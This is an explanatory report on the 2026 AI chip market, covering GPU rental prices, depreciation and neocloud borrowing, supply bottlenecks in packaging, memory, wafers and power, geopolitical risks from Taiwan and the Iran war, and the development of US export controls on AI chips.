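An AI chip normally loses value when newer chips can do the same work for less money, but only if customers can get the newer chips. By March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Companies that couldn't get Blackwell chips had to bid for H100s, and companies that already had H100s renewed their contracts, some at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier. In November, Nvidia told investors that some multi-year renewals for H100-generation chips were at up to twice the original price, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written news brief.

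The H200's rent rose far more than the H100's, going from 1.4 times the H100's in early September to 2.3 times by late November. The H200's main advantage is better memory, which suggests that the demand for it came from customers running large models. Customers who mainly wanted arithmetic would have had little reason to pay that premium.

Rising rents for old chips also matter to an accounting dispute over how long chips last. Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life, and the yearly share, called depreciation, reduces their reported profit. Depreciation on a $78,000 installation is $13,000 a year over six years and $26,000 a year over three. CoreWeave uses six years, and Nebius moved from four years to five in January 2026, according to *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026). The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that large technology companies were inflating their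 profits by overestimating how long their chips would last.

The 2026 rents are evidence against Burry. The H100 was four years old in September and cost more to rent than it had a month earlier. Hashrate Index found that sellers of refurbished H100 servers were asking 76% of the price of new ones. But the servers may not have sold at that price, and a chip that is worth a lot in a shortage can be worth very little afterwards. Older chips will face a harder test of their value in 2027, when Nvidia's next generation arrives in volume.

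Old chips also take up electricity that newer ones could use. At late-November prices, renting out an H100 brought in about $2.10 an hour per kilowatt of site power, and a B300 about $4.30. A data centre that can't get more power has a reason to remove H100s well before they break.

### What pushed rents up

SemiAnalysis attributes the early price rise mostly to AI agents, which produce far more text than chatbots do. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in about a quarter, from $9 billion to over $30 billion, with much of the demand coming from its programming tool, Claude Code. Image and video generation also added to demand for chips. Tunguz found that every major model release since September 2025 came before or alongside a jump in B200 prices. But developers release major models every few weeks, so almost any jump would fall close to a release.

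The evidence for this explanation is weaker for the autumn. Cailianshe reported data from the payments company Ramp on what tens of thousands of American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Their spending jumped 42% in July, then grew only 1.5% in August and September combined and 1.65% in October. B200 rents kept climbing through those months. On 23 November they were still 48% higher than in late August, while the price of Anthropic's tokens had almost halved.

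Ramp's data improved in mid-November, when spending was up 12% from a month earlier. A different dataset, in EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), shows spending up 40% in October and 8% in November. The two datasets differ widely for October, probably because they cover different customers. Neither counts the compute that developers use for their own research and training, or the capacity they rent ahead of expected demand, which may explain some of the autumn rise.

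More expensive memory also raised costs. A shortage in the chip supply chain put contract prices for two common types of memory on track to reach four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen. If this added $10,000 per chip to the price of a server, it would add $0.29 per rented hour over five years, whereas B200 rents rose by more than $7. The indirect effect was probably larger. SemiAnalysis reports that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters because of server prices, so fewer chips reached the market.

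Tighter credit works much the same way. CoreWeave's 2026 borrowing is the clearest record of it. The rates below are added to SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in dollars.

| Month | Loan | Rate above SOFR | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $8.5 billion | 2.25 points | Investment-grade |
| May | $3.1 billion | 4.50 points | Contracts with two large customers below investment grade |
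| August | $2.6 billion | 5.50 points | Shorter contracts with a range of customers |

Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Secures $8.5B for AI Cloud Expansion* describes the March loan, CoreWeave announced the terms of the May one, and Feeley gives the August rate. Each loan had weaker backing than the last, so the table doesn't reflect tighter credit alone. In May, investors wanted more of the loan than CoreWeave was selling, and the rate fell by half a point during the sale. The August loan runs for about five years, but the contracts backing it average three years (CoreWeave, 2026), so the lenders are betting that someone will still want the chips in year four. They also required CoreWeave's borrowing unit to earn at least 1.35 times its debt payments, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

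In the B300 example, borrowing at the August rate instead of the March rate adds only about $0.18 an hour. Credit matters more when a neocloud can't borrow at all. By October, Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" lending to companies that depend on AI data centres. Musk's company SpaceX competes with neoclouds and had just borrowed $40 billion for chips, but other evidence also suggests that borrowing had become harder. Nebius took a 364-day loan while it waited for the bond market to improve, according to Second Order's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). The Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates, as The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reported.

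Lenders have good reasons to be cautious. Depreciation takes up about half of neoclouds' revenue and interest another fifth, according to 中财网's *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (2026). It also cites an estimate that a 15% fall in prices would make short rentals a bad investment. Used clusters are also hard to value. About 9% of data centre GPUs fail each year, so a cluster is worth much less without the team that keeps it running, according to McNulty's *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (2026).

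Feeley illustrates the danger with a $1 billion cluster that secures a $700 million loan. If the cluster's resale value had followed SemiAnalysis's composite index from late 2023 to October 2025, it would have fallen to $430 million. That period ends just before contract rents began to rise. If the value had followed one-year contract prices instead, it would have fallen to about $570 million and then recovered to $790 million by March 2026. The cluster can therefore appear to be worth more or less than the loan depending on the index and the month, and that uncertainty is itself a reason for lenders to charge more.

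Together, demand from agents and the shortage of new chips explain well why rental prices rose in the first half of 2026. Memory and credit worsened the shortage by slowing construction, but their direct effect on costs was too small to explain price rises of several dollars an hour.

### The price cuts of late November

In the last week of November, SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs of "a broader pricing cooldown". SpaceX had cut the rent on small Blackwell clusters from about $15 to $15.50 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, as 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) also reported. SpaceX was offering those chips to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price.

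The first of these changes brought the price for small customers to about what Anthropic and Google already paid, so SpaceX only removed a premium for small orders and left its bulk price alone. Musk replied on 28 November that SpaceX's average rental price was still rising. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he wrote that groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is consistent with the reported price cut.

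The H200 offer is more worrying for chip owners. SpaceX listed the chips months ahead at 23% below the going rate, presumably because it expects rents to fall, and it knows better than most how much new capacity is on the way. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in the same weeks. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, cites a JPMorgan estimate that AI chip shipments will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New American limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in South-East Asia may also send some of the supply there back to the United States.

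So far, rental prices have partly retreated. The B300 had fallen 24% from its October peak by 23 November. By 28 November the H200 and B200 had risen again, and the B200 still cost about four times as much as in early March. SemiAnalysis did not think the market had peaked. In its model, it assumes $12 an hour for a GB300, which is at the top of SpaceX's new range, and new Blackwell clusters remain profitable at that price. In the worked example, a B300 rent of $10.85 could fall by half and still cover the cost. Rents could therefore fall a long way before owners of new chips lose money, although a neocloud that borrowed on the assumption of $10 an hour would be in financial trouble much sooner.

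### Who pays which price

The largest developers don't always pay the least per hour. Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). If the site has about 200,000 chips, as McNulty reports, that is roughly $8.50 per chip per hour, well above the spring index price of a B200. The number of chips may have changed, and the rent may cover other things. Still, a developer that needs a huge connected cluster at once has few sellers to choose from. Size does give developers better access and more flexibility. Anthropic and Google can leave their SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice, and developers with older five-year contracts avoided the 2026 price rises altogether.

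Start-ups mostly rent for one to three years, usually paying about a quarter in advance. In the spring many had trouble finding chips at any price. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out.

Renting 64 H100s for a month would cost a university group about $128,000 at the mid-October transaction price, $165,000 at the median advertised price and $346,000 at a hyperscaler's list price. A one-year contract at the March price is cheaper per hour, but the group would have to commit to $1.3 million and pay about $330,000 of it up front, which few research grants allow. Grants are also fixed sums, so a price increase like Nebius's, from $2.95 to $4.50, cuts the hours a group can rent by a third.

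Buyers outside the United States pay the same dollar prices but also face exchange-rate risk. If their currency loses 10% against the dollar, their rent in that currency rises by 11%. The indices show little about regional price differences because publishers often combine prices from providers in several countries. CF Benchmarks, for example, averages prices from the French company Scaleway and the Finnish company Verda with those from American neoclouds. For some foreign buyers, price matters less than US export rules, which may stop them from renting the chips at all.

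## Which parts of the supply chain limit how many AI chips are made?

A B300 rented in late November for more than twice what it cost to supply, so chip companies have a strong incentive to make more. Shortages have limited production, and the scarcest input has changed over time. It was advanced packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. The next is likely to be leading-edge wafers, from which TSMC makes the processors.

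### How the bottleneck moved

The best evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which estimates how much of each part went to the four leading American chip designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The researchers multiplied the number of chips each company sold or held in stock by the amount of each part in a chip. They then shifted the results back 12 weeks for wafers and 8 weeks for packaging and memory, to match when factories used them.

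Packaging ran short first. In TSMC's CoWoS process, the logic die and the memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with wiring far denser than ordinary packaging allows. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC expanded CoWoS capacity during 2025, and the designers' share of output fell to 80–85% even though they built more chips.

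HBM became scarcer as the packaging shortage eased. Chinese companies bought large amounts of it until new US export controls blocked the sales, and Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone. In the fourth quarter of 2024, about 38% of HBM supply went to buyers other than the four chip designers or stayed unsold. By the second half of 2025, those four were buying almost all of it because they were making more chips and each new chip needed more memory. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as an H200.

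The data don't support a figure much more exact than "almost all." In about 5% of Epoch AI's simulations for 2025, the four designers' estimated use of HBM exceeded the world's supply, which is impossible. The annual totals agree with several outside estimates, but the quarterly ones are less certain.

Leading-edge wafers limited AI chip production less than HBM and CoWoS did. The four designers used only about 11% of these wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones, PCs and network equipment need them too. An AI chip designer that wanted more wafers could outbid a phone company. But almost all the bidders for HBM and CoWoS were making AI chips, so a higher bid mostly moved supply from one AI chip to another.

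That cushion could disappear quickly. If the designers doubled their wafer use every year and TSMC's capacity stayed the same, their share would rise from 11% to 44% in two years. TSMC is adding capacity, but Nvidia's Rubin chips are also moving to its 3-nanometre process, so AI chips will take a larger share of the newest production lines.

| Part | Main manufacturers | Share used by the four designers | When it is the tightest limit |
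|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | Nearly all at the peak, 80–85% by late 2025 | Late 2024 to early 2025 |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all in the second half of 2025 | From 2025, probably through 2027 |
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC | About 11% in 2024 and 2025 | Increasingly over the next few years |

### What memory costs

The four designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase, much of it because the designers bought more chips with more memory in each. HBM's share of component costs rose from around half at the start of 2024 to two-thirds at the end of 2025.

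In 2026 the increase came mostly from higher prices, and it spread well beyond AI chips. HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones, PCs and servers. The three companies that make 97% of HBM shifted production from standard DRAM to HBM, as Grunewald and Akula explain in *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). DRAM prices rose by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025. Contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to the market researcher TrendForce, as reported in Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026).

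TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from another research firm, Counterpoint, showing that DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. By then AI was also raising demand for ordinary memory directly, because agents do much of their work on general-purpose servers.

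Memory prices are still rising, but more slowly. TrendForce expected increases of 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for all DRAM including HBM in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported that flash storage was also heading for a 15–20% rise. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027 start at 5–10% and shrink to 0–5%, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, these increases would make conventional DRAM 8% to 31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than a year before. Counterpoint expects prices to level off around the middle of 2027.

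TrendForce also forecasts that HBM4, the newest generation, will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At those prices, as much memory as a B300 has would cost $6,900 to $12,700. Epoch AI illustrates Nvidia's margins with a chip that costs Nvidia $10,000 and sells for $40,000. At the top of TrendForce's range, the memory alone would cost more than that $10,000. Nvidia would have to accept a lower margin or charge more, but even the full $12,700, spread over five years, would add only $0.36 to the cost of each rented hour.

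The effect on total budgets is larger, because data centres also need memory outside their AI chips. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash make up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will make up 68% in 2027, when it expects their total spending to grow by 50%. These figures imply that their spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 9% in 2027.

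That August forecast is still plausible. Because so much of the 2026 price rise came late in the year, TrendForce's more recent quarterly forecasts imply that the average DRAM price in 2027 will be nearly 60% above the 2026 average. At that price, the cloud companies would have to buy about 37% more memory to reach the August figure. Price caps in their contracts could keep their spending lower.

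### Who gets the scarce parts

Unlike start-ups that design AI chips, the largest customers can fund new production capacity before it is built. Some have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines for them.

Multi-year contracts have a similar effect. Yicai reports that North American cloud companies finished negotiating theirs in the third quarter and then ordered more server memory, which was the main reason contract prices rose. Price caps now cover nearly half of DRAM purchases, so later increases fall mainly on buyers without caps. If the average price rises 12% and capped buyers pay 5% more, the other half of the market pays about 19% more.

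The caps probably also explain why DRAM revenue grew only 24.5% in the third quarter even though contract prices reportedly rose 40%. Unless shipments fell sharply, a lot of memory must have sold for less than the reported contract price. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that price bands in long-term contracts were keeping some sellers' server memory prices from rising as fast as the market.

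Memory manufacturers are moving capacity to servers so fast that phone companies' quotas remain tight even though phone production is shrinking. PC makers received the amounts they had agreed for 2026 but may get less in 2027. They kept buying in the fourth quarter, even though expensive memory was hurting laptop sales, because they expected the shortage to continue. Counterpoint expects price-sensitive phone buyers in emerging markets to be among the most affected.

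Even very large companies are adjusting. In November, Apple was close to a multi-year DRAM contract with Samsung, according to a Korean newspaper report cited by EconoTimes. Tesla cut the memory in its AI4.5 vehicle computer from 32 to 24 gigabytes. Elon Musk said bandwidth limits made the larger amount unnecessary, but also that rising memory and storage prices had doubled the cost of the previous model, according to a summary in seldon.report's *Live Wire* (2026).

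Smaller AI chip designers have more trouble getting parts, because most need the same ones as Nvidia. In late 2025, everyone outside the leading four had to share the remaining 15–20% of CoWoS output, and almost no HBM was left. Export controls prevent Chinese designers from buying HBM directly, which has left Huawei dependent on its stockpile.

The HBM shortage also complicates American policy on chip sales to China. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, a company that wants a licence to export H200s there must show that the exports won't reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. But while HBM is sold out, companies probably couldn't make many new H200s without taking memory from other chips. 100,000 H200s contain as much HBM as about 49,000 B300s.

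### Power, transformers and grid connections

A finished chip is useless without a data centre that can power it. In April, the World Economic Forum (2026) described electricity as the main obstacle to expanding the use of AI. The difficulty is usually getting enough power rather than paying for it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that running an H100 takes about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices. Even when rented at $2 an hour, the chip earns more than $15,000 a year, so operators could easily pay several times as much for power.

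JPMorgan forecasts 23.3 million AI chips for 2027. If each needed 1.4 kilowatts of site power, as an H100 does, together they would need about 33 gigawatts. That is more than ten times the average of 2.9 gigawatts of electricity used in 2024 by TSMC, the company that makes most of these chips.

The limits apply at different stages of a project. The grid connection comes first, because a developer needs a utility's agreement before it can commit to a site. In crowded areas, getting that agreement can take years. Construction is then delayed by waits for transformers and switchgear, which bring the power down to a usable voltage. Large transformers often take two years or more to arrive. A shortage of grid connections or electrical equipment in 2026 mostly limits the capacity that opens in 2027 and 2028. Developers can avoid part of the wait by generating their own electricity, usually from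 gas, but then they need turbines and a fuel supply.

The United States has an advantage in fuelling data centres once they are running, because it produces more gas than it uses. Gas supplies about 40% of the power for American data centres, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Star's *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* (2026).

Chips and power can both be in short supply at the same time, because one company may have a powered building but no chips while another has chips it can't power. In the spring of 2026, chips were clearly scarcer than power. Reports of unsold Nvidia servers in November suggest that some buyers had become limited more by power, credit or demand than by chip supply. If chip shipments grow by more than 40% in 2027, as JPMorgan expects, more companies will be able to get chips faster than they can power them.

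### What a Taiwan crisis would do

Taiwan is the greatest geographic risk because TSMC makes and packages nearly all advanced AI chips there. As of January 2026, 94% of American GPU imports came from Taiwan, according to Chmura, an economic research firm. A new plant in Arizona does little to reduce this risk if its dies still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

If production in Taiwan stopped, chips already in data centres would keep running, and the United States would still have most of the world's AI compute. But the world's stock, which has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, would stop growing once the finished chips in transit had arrived, except for what Huawei and a few others could make elsewhere. Developers could no longer count on having several times as much compute the following year, and rents for existing chips would probably rise sharply.

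Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cut first-year GDP by 23% in South Korea, 11% in China, 10.9% in the European Union and 6.6% in the United States, according to Insurance Journal (2026). These estimates include losses well beyond the chip industry. China could also try to coerce Taiwan with a blockade.

Daniel Carey's *China is more exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions than the US* (Epoch AI, October 2026) uses input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. The tables make it possible to count the chips a carmaker buys inside parts such as brakes and dashboards, as well as the few it may buy directly. Carey modelled both a shock to Taiwan's output and a decoupling of supply chains, and concluded that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. One likely reason is that China assembles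 so much of the world's electronics, often with imported chips.

This result comes from input–output tables, which cover whole economies, where most chips go into ordinary products such as phones, cars and machinery. Although a crisis could hurt China's economy more than America's, it would probably hurt American frontier AI developers more than Chinese ones. American companies buy most of the advanced chips that Taiwan makes, while Chinese developers already get part of their supply from Huawei, which can't use TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict would threaten the future of the American AI industry.

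### The Gulf and the war in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began with Iran at the end of February 2026 mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. In April, Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) described a threat to the industrial inputs that chipmakers need. In Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), Josh You considered what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months, and was much less worried about chip production.

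The closure cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices rose by around 70% in Europe and Asia. Taiwan and South Korea get 30–40% of their electricity from gas. But TSMC's electricity cost about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue, and its operating margin is above 50%. By one estimate, power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip factories. Rationing would be more dangerous than high prices, but both governments would probably cut off other industries first.

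The same reasoning applies to helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers. The Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium. If that supply were lost, the remaining two-thirds would still be nearly three times what chipmakers need, since semiconductors account for 24% of helium use by one estimate. Chipmakers can outbid most other users, provided that suppliers can deliver the gas. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* lists bromine as another material that chipmakers get from the Gulf.

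Data centres seem to face more risk than chip factories. Existing data centres in Europe and Asia would keep running, but an energy shock that raised total costs by 10–20% could cause some planned projects to be cancelled. In the Gulf, Iran attacked Oracle and Amazon data centres and threatened Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI that is planned to exceed one gigawatt. The Middle East Institute argues that the Gulf states will continue with their plans anyway, because AI is too important to their economic future.

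Gulf investment may matter more to AI than the data centers in the region. Gulf funds invest tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, and a long loss of oil revenue would reduce that. Total AI investment may soon exceed $1 trillion a year, though, and most of it comes from technology companies' own profits and the bond market. That weighs against your view that reduced Gulf investment is possibly the most important direct effect of the war.

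Chip sales since April, including the third-quarter jump in Google's TPUs, are consistent with this analysis.

### Materials from China

Chipmakers' high profits let them outbid other buyers for scarce materials, but don't help if a government refuses to sell. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials. Even that small share could matter a lot, because a factory can stop for lack of one cheap material.

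The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) considers full self-sufficiency unrealistic for the American chip industry. It recommends keeping mineral reserves and approving second suppliers in advance. Approval is the slow part because a chipmaker has to test a new source of gas or chemicals before using it in production, which is hard to do once a shortage has begun.

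## How do US export controls decide who may buy or rent AI chips?

The United States decides who gets advanced AI chips mainly by requiring a licence for certain sales and refusing many applications. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip's speed, where it is going, who owns the buyer and, since November 2026, who will use the chip over a network. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, so a sale between two Asian companies can need a US licence.

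### How a control works

BIS keeps a list of goods that may need a licence, and speed usually determines whether a chip is on it. Since October 2023, the main entry for AI chips has covered data centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The entry also covers some slower chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Otherwise a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips that are fast for their size.

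A chip on the list needs a licence only for some destinations. BIS sorts countries into groups and is strictest with Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS treats Macau the same way. Listed chips also need a licence for countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, which exist for other security reasons and include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. France is in none of these groups, so a French company can normally buy Nvidia servers without a licence.

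US controls on AI chips depend on who owns the buyer as well as where it is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats a company as Chinese if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in China, so a Beijing company can't legally get around the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named firms, such as Huawei, that face restrictions on far more than AI chips.

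Exporters can sometimes get a licence to sell a restricted chip, depending on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application, so approval is possible but not assured. BIS can open or close a market by switching between these two policies, without changing the list of controlled chips.

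The foreign direct product rule gives the US jurisdiction over foreign-made chips. It covers certain goods made abroad with American technology or in factories that depend on American equipment. TSMC's factories depend on this equipment, so US export controls apply to an Nvidia chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia and to a fast chip that TSMC makes for a Chinese designer.

### The rules from October 2022 to 2025

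BIS introduced the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. They covered chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600, met both tests. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a slightly worse chip, the A800, which had the same processor speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. It later offered them a similarly modified version of the H100.

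In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for link speed, which brought both of these chips under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad and to more countries. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 (296 × 8) is just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of the new controls began for a chip of its size. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's rated speed, but its memory is about 20% faster, so it was much more useful for running models than you would expect from its TPP.

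BIS required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and in July the government said it would start granting licences. In under four years, Nvidia had designed three chips to fit American thresholds, and the government changed the rules after each one went on sale.

Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was extending its controls to the rest of the supply chain. In October 2024, its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* gave trusted foreign data centres a way to get approval in advance. In December, BIS issued its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, along with the memory controls that ended Chinese companies' stockpiling of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

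In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* required chip factories to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data centre chip unless they could show otherwise in one of several approved ways. The rule makes it harder for a Chinese company to order AI chips from TSMC through an intermediary that claims to be making something else.

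### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious rule of the period never took effect in practice. The Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in its last week. The rule would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Its other main part, described in Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), would have controlled the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models.

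The rule sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely, while countries under an arms embargo could buy practically nothing. Most other countries each had a national limit of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, although companies that met American security standards could exceed it. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year didn't count towards the limit. A country such as India or Malaysia would have had to rely largely on data centres run by approved companies, many of them American. The rule would have moved new capacity towards the United States and its closest allies and, in other countries, towards the hyperscalers.

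The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given exporters 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Lawyers were unsure which parts still applied, because the rule had also written some older BIS guidance into law.

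BIS formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, but its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies to foreign-made chips going to any country, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States has therefore dropped the worldwide licence requirement but kept the worldwide jurisdiction it would need to add more countries later.

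### The January 2026 rule for the H200

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing license applications for some chip sales to China case by case, instead of presuming it would deny them. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) applies to chips with both a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

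| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Policy for a buyer in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H200 easily meets both limits, while the B200 exceeds the speed limit by 71% and the memory limit by 23%. The AMD chip is within 1% of the speed limit, and BIS names it in the rule as an example of a chip that qualifies, so BIS probably set that limit with the AMD chip in mind.

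Passing these tests only makes an application eligible for review. The exporter must also certify that its sales to China won't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, measured in TPP and counted separately for each model. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers, it could sell up to 500,000 in China. That would increase China's computing power, roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, by about a quarter. US shipments are counted from the model's launch to the date of the application, so the limit stops rising when American customers switch to newer chips.

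The cap also discourages chips made only for China. If Nvidia halved a B200, the resulting chip would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, which would meet both limits. But the cap is half of a chip's American sales, so Nvidia couldn't export any unless it also sold the chip in the United States. Starting to sell it there wouldn't help, because the rule's summary says the policy covers only chips that were already on sale there when BIS published the rule. The exporter also has to explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. The designs that came after the 2022 and 2023 rules would not have qualified for this policy.

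The exporter must also show that the sale won't delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, or take factory capacity away from similar or more advanced chips for American users. Read strictly, this would have stopped most sales during the 2026 shortage. BIS has room to read it more loosely, since "normal lead times" can be long when chips are sold out.

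Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must check that the chips match the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch. The buyer has to describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of the Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely. The rules exclude military and intelligence users. They also bar transferring a model trained on the chips to a user that BIS doesn't know about, unless BIS agrees.

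BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result. The new policy covers only shipments from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A presumption of denial still applies to H200s intended for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, or that a dealer in Singapore wants to resell to Shenzhen. The January rule therefore favours direct sales that BIS can inspect over sales through intermediaries. Beijing also influences how many H200s Chinese firms buy.

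### What the government charges

The US government takes 25% on H200 sales to China through an import tariff, which President Trump imposed by proclamation on 14 January 2026. The export rule, which took effect the next day, contains no charge.

The United States can collect an import tariff on H200s bound for China because its export rule requires them to go to the United States first for testing. The chips are made in Taiwan and could otherwise be flown straight to China. The tariff is due when they arrive in the United States, and comes to $7,500 on an H200 with a customs value of $30,000. The proclamation exempted chips for American data centres, so an American buyer of the same model doesn't pay the tariff.

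The government had good legal reasons to do it this way, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind BIS's controls, forbids fees for licence applications. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chips such as the H20, but later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet issued a regulation to put this into effect. In December 2025, Trump had announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers and take 25%, without explaining how.

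The tariff gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. At $7,500 per chip, the tariff on the 500,000 chips in the example above would raise $3.75 billion. The tariff also makes the H200 more expensive for Chinese buyers or less profitable for Nvidia, which makes Huawei's chips slightly more competitive.

### The November 2026 rule on renting

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could generally rent one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that American controls therefore didn't stop data centres from serving customers who were barred from receiving the hardware.

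The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the site will provide a "significant" amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). The rule took effect on 19 November. Its purpose is to reach data centres outside the embargoed countries too, although Johnson's report describes it as a restriction on data centres within them.

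"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. For H100s, this gives

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

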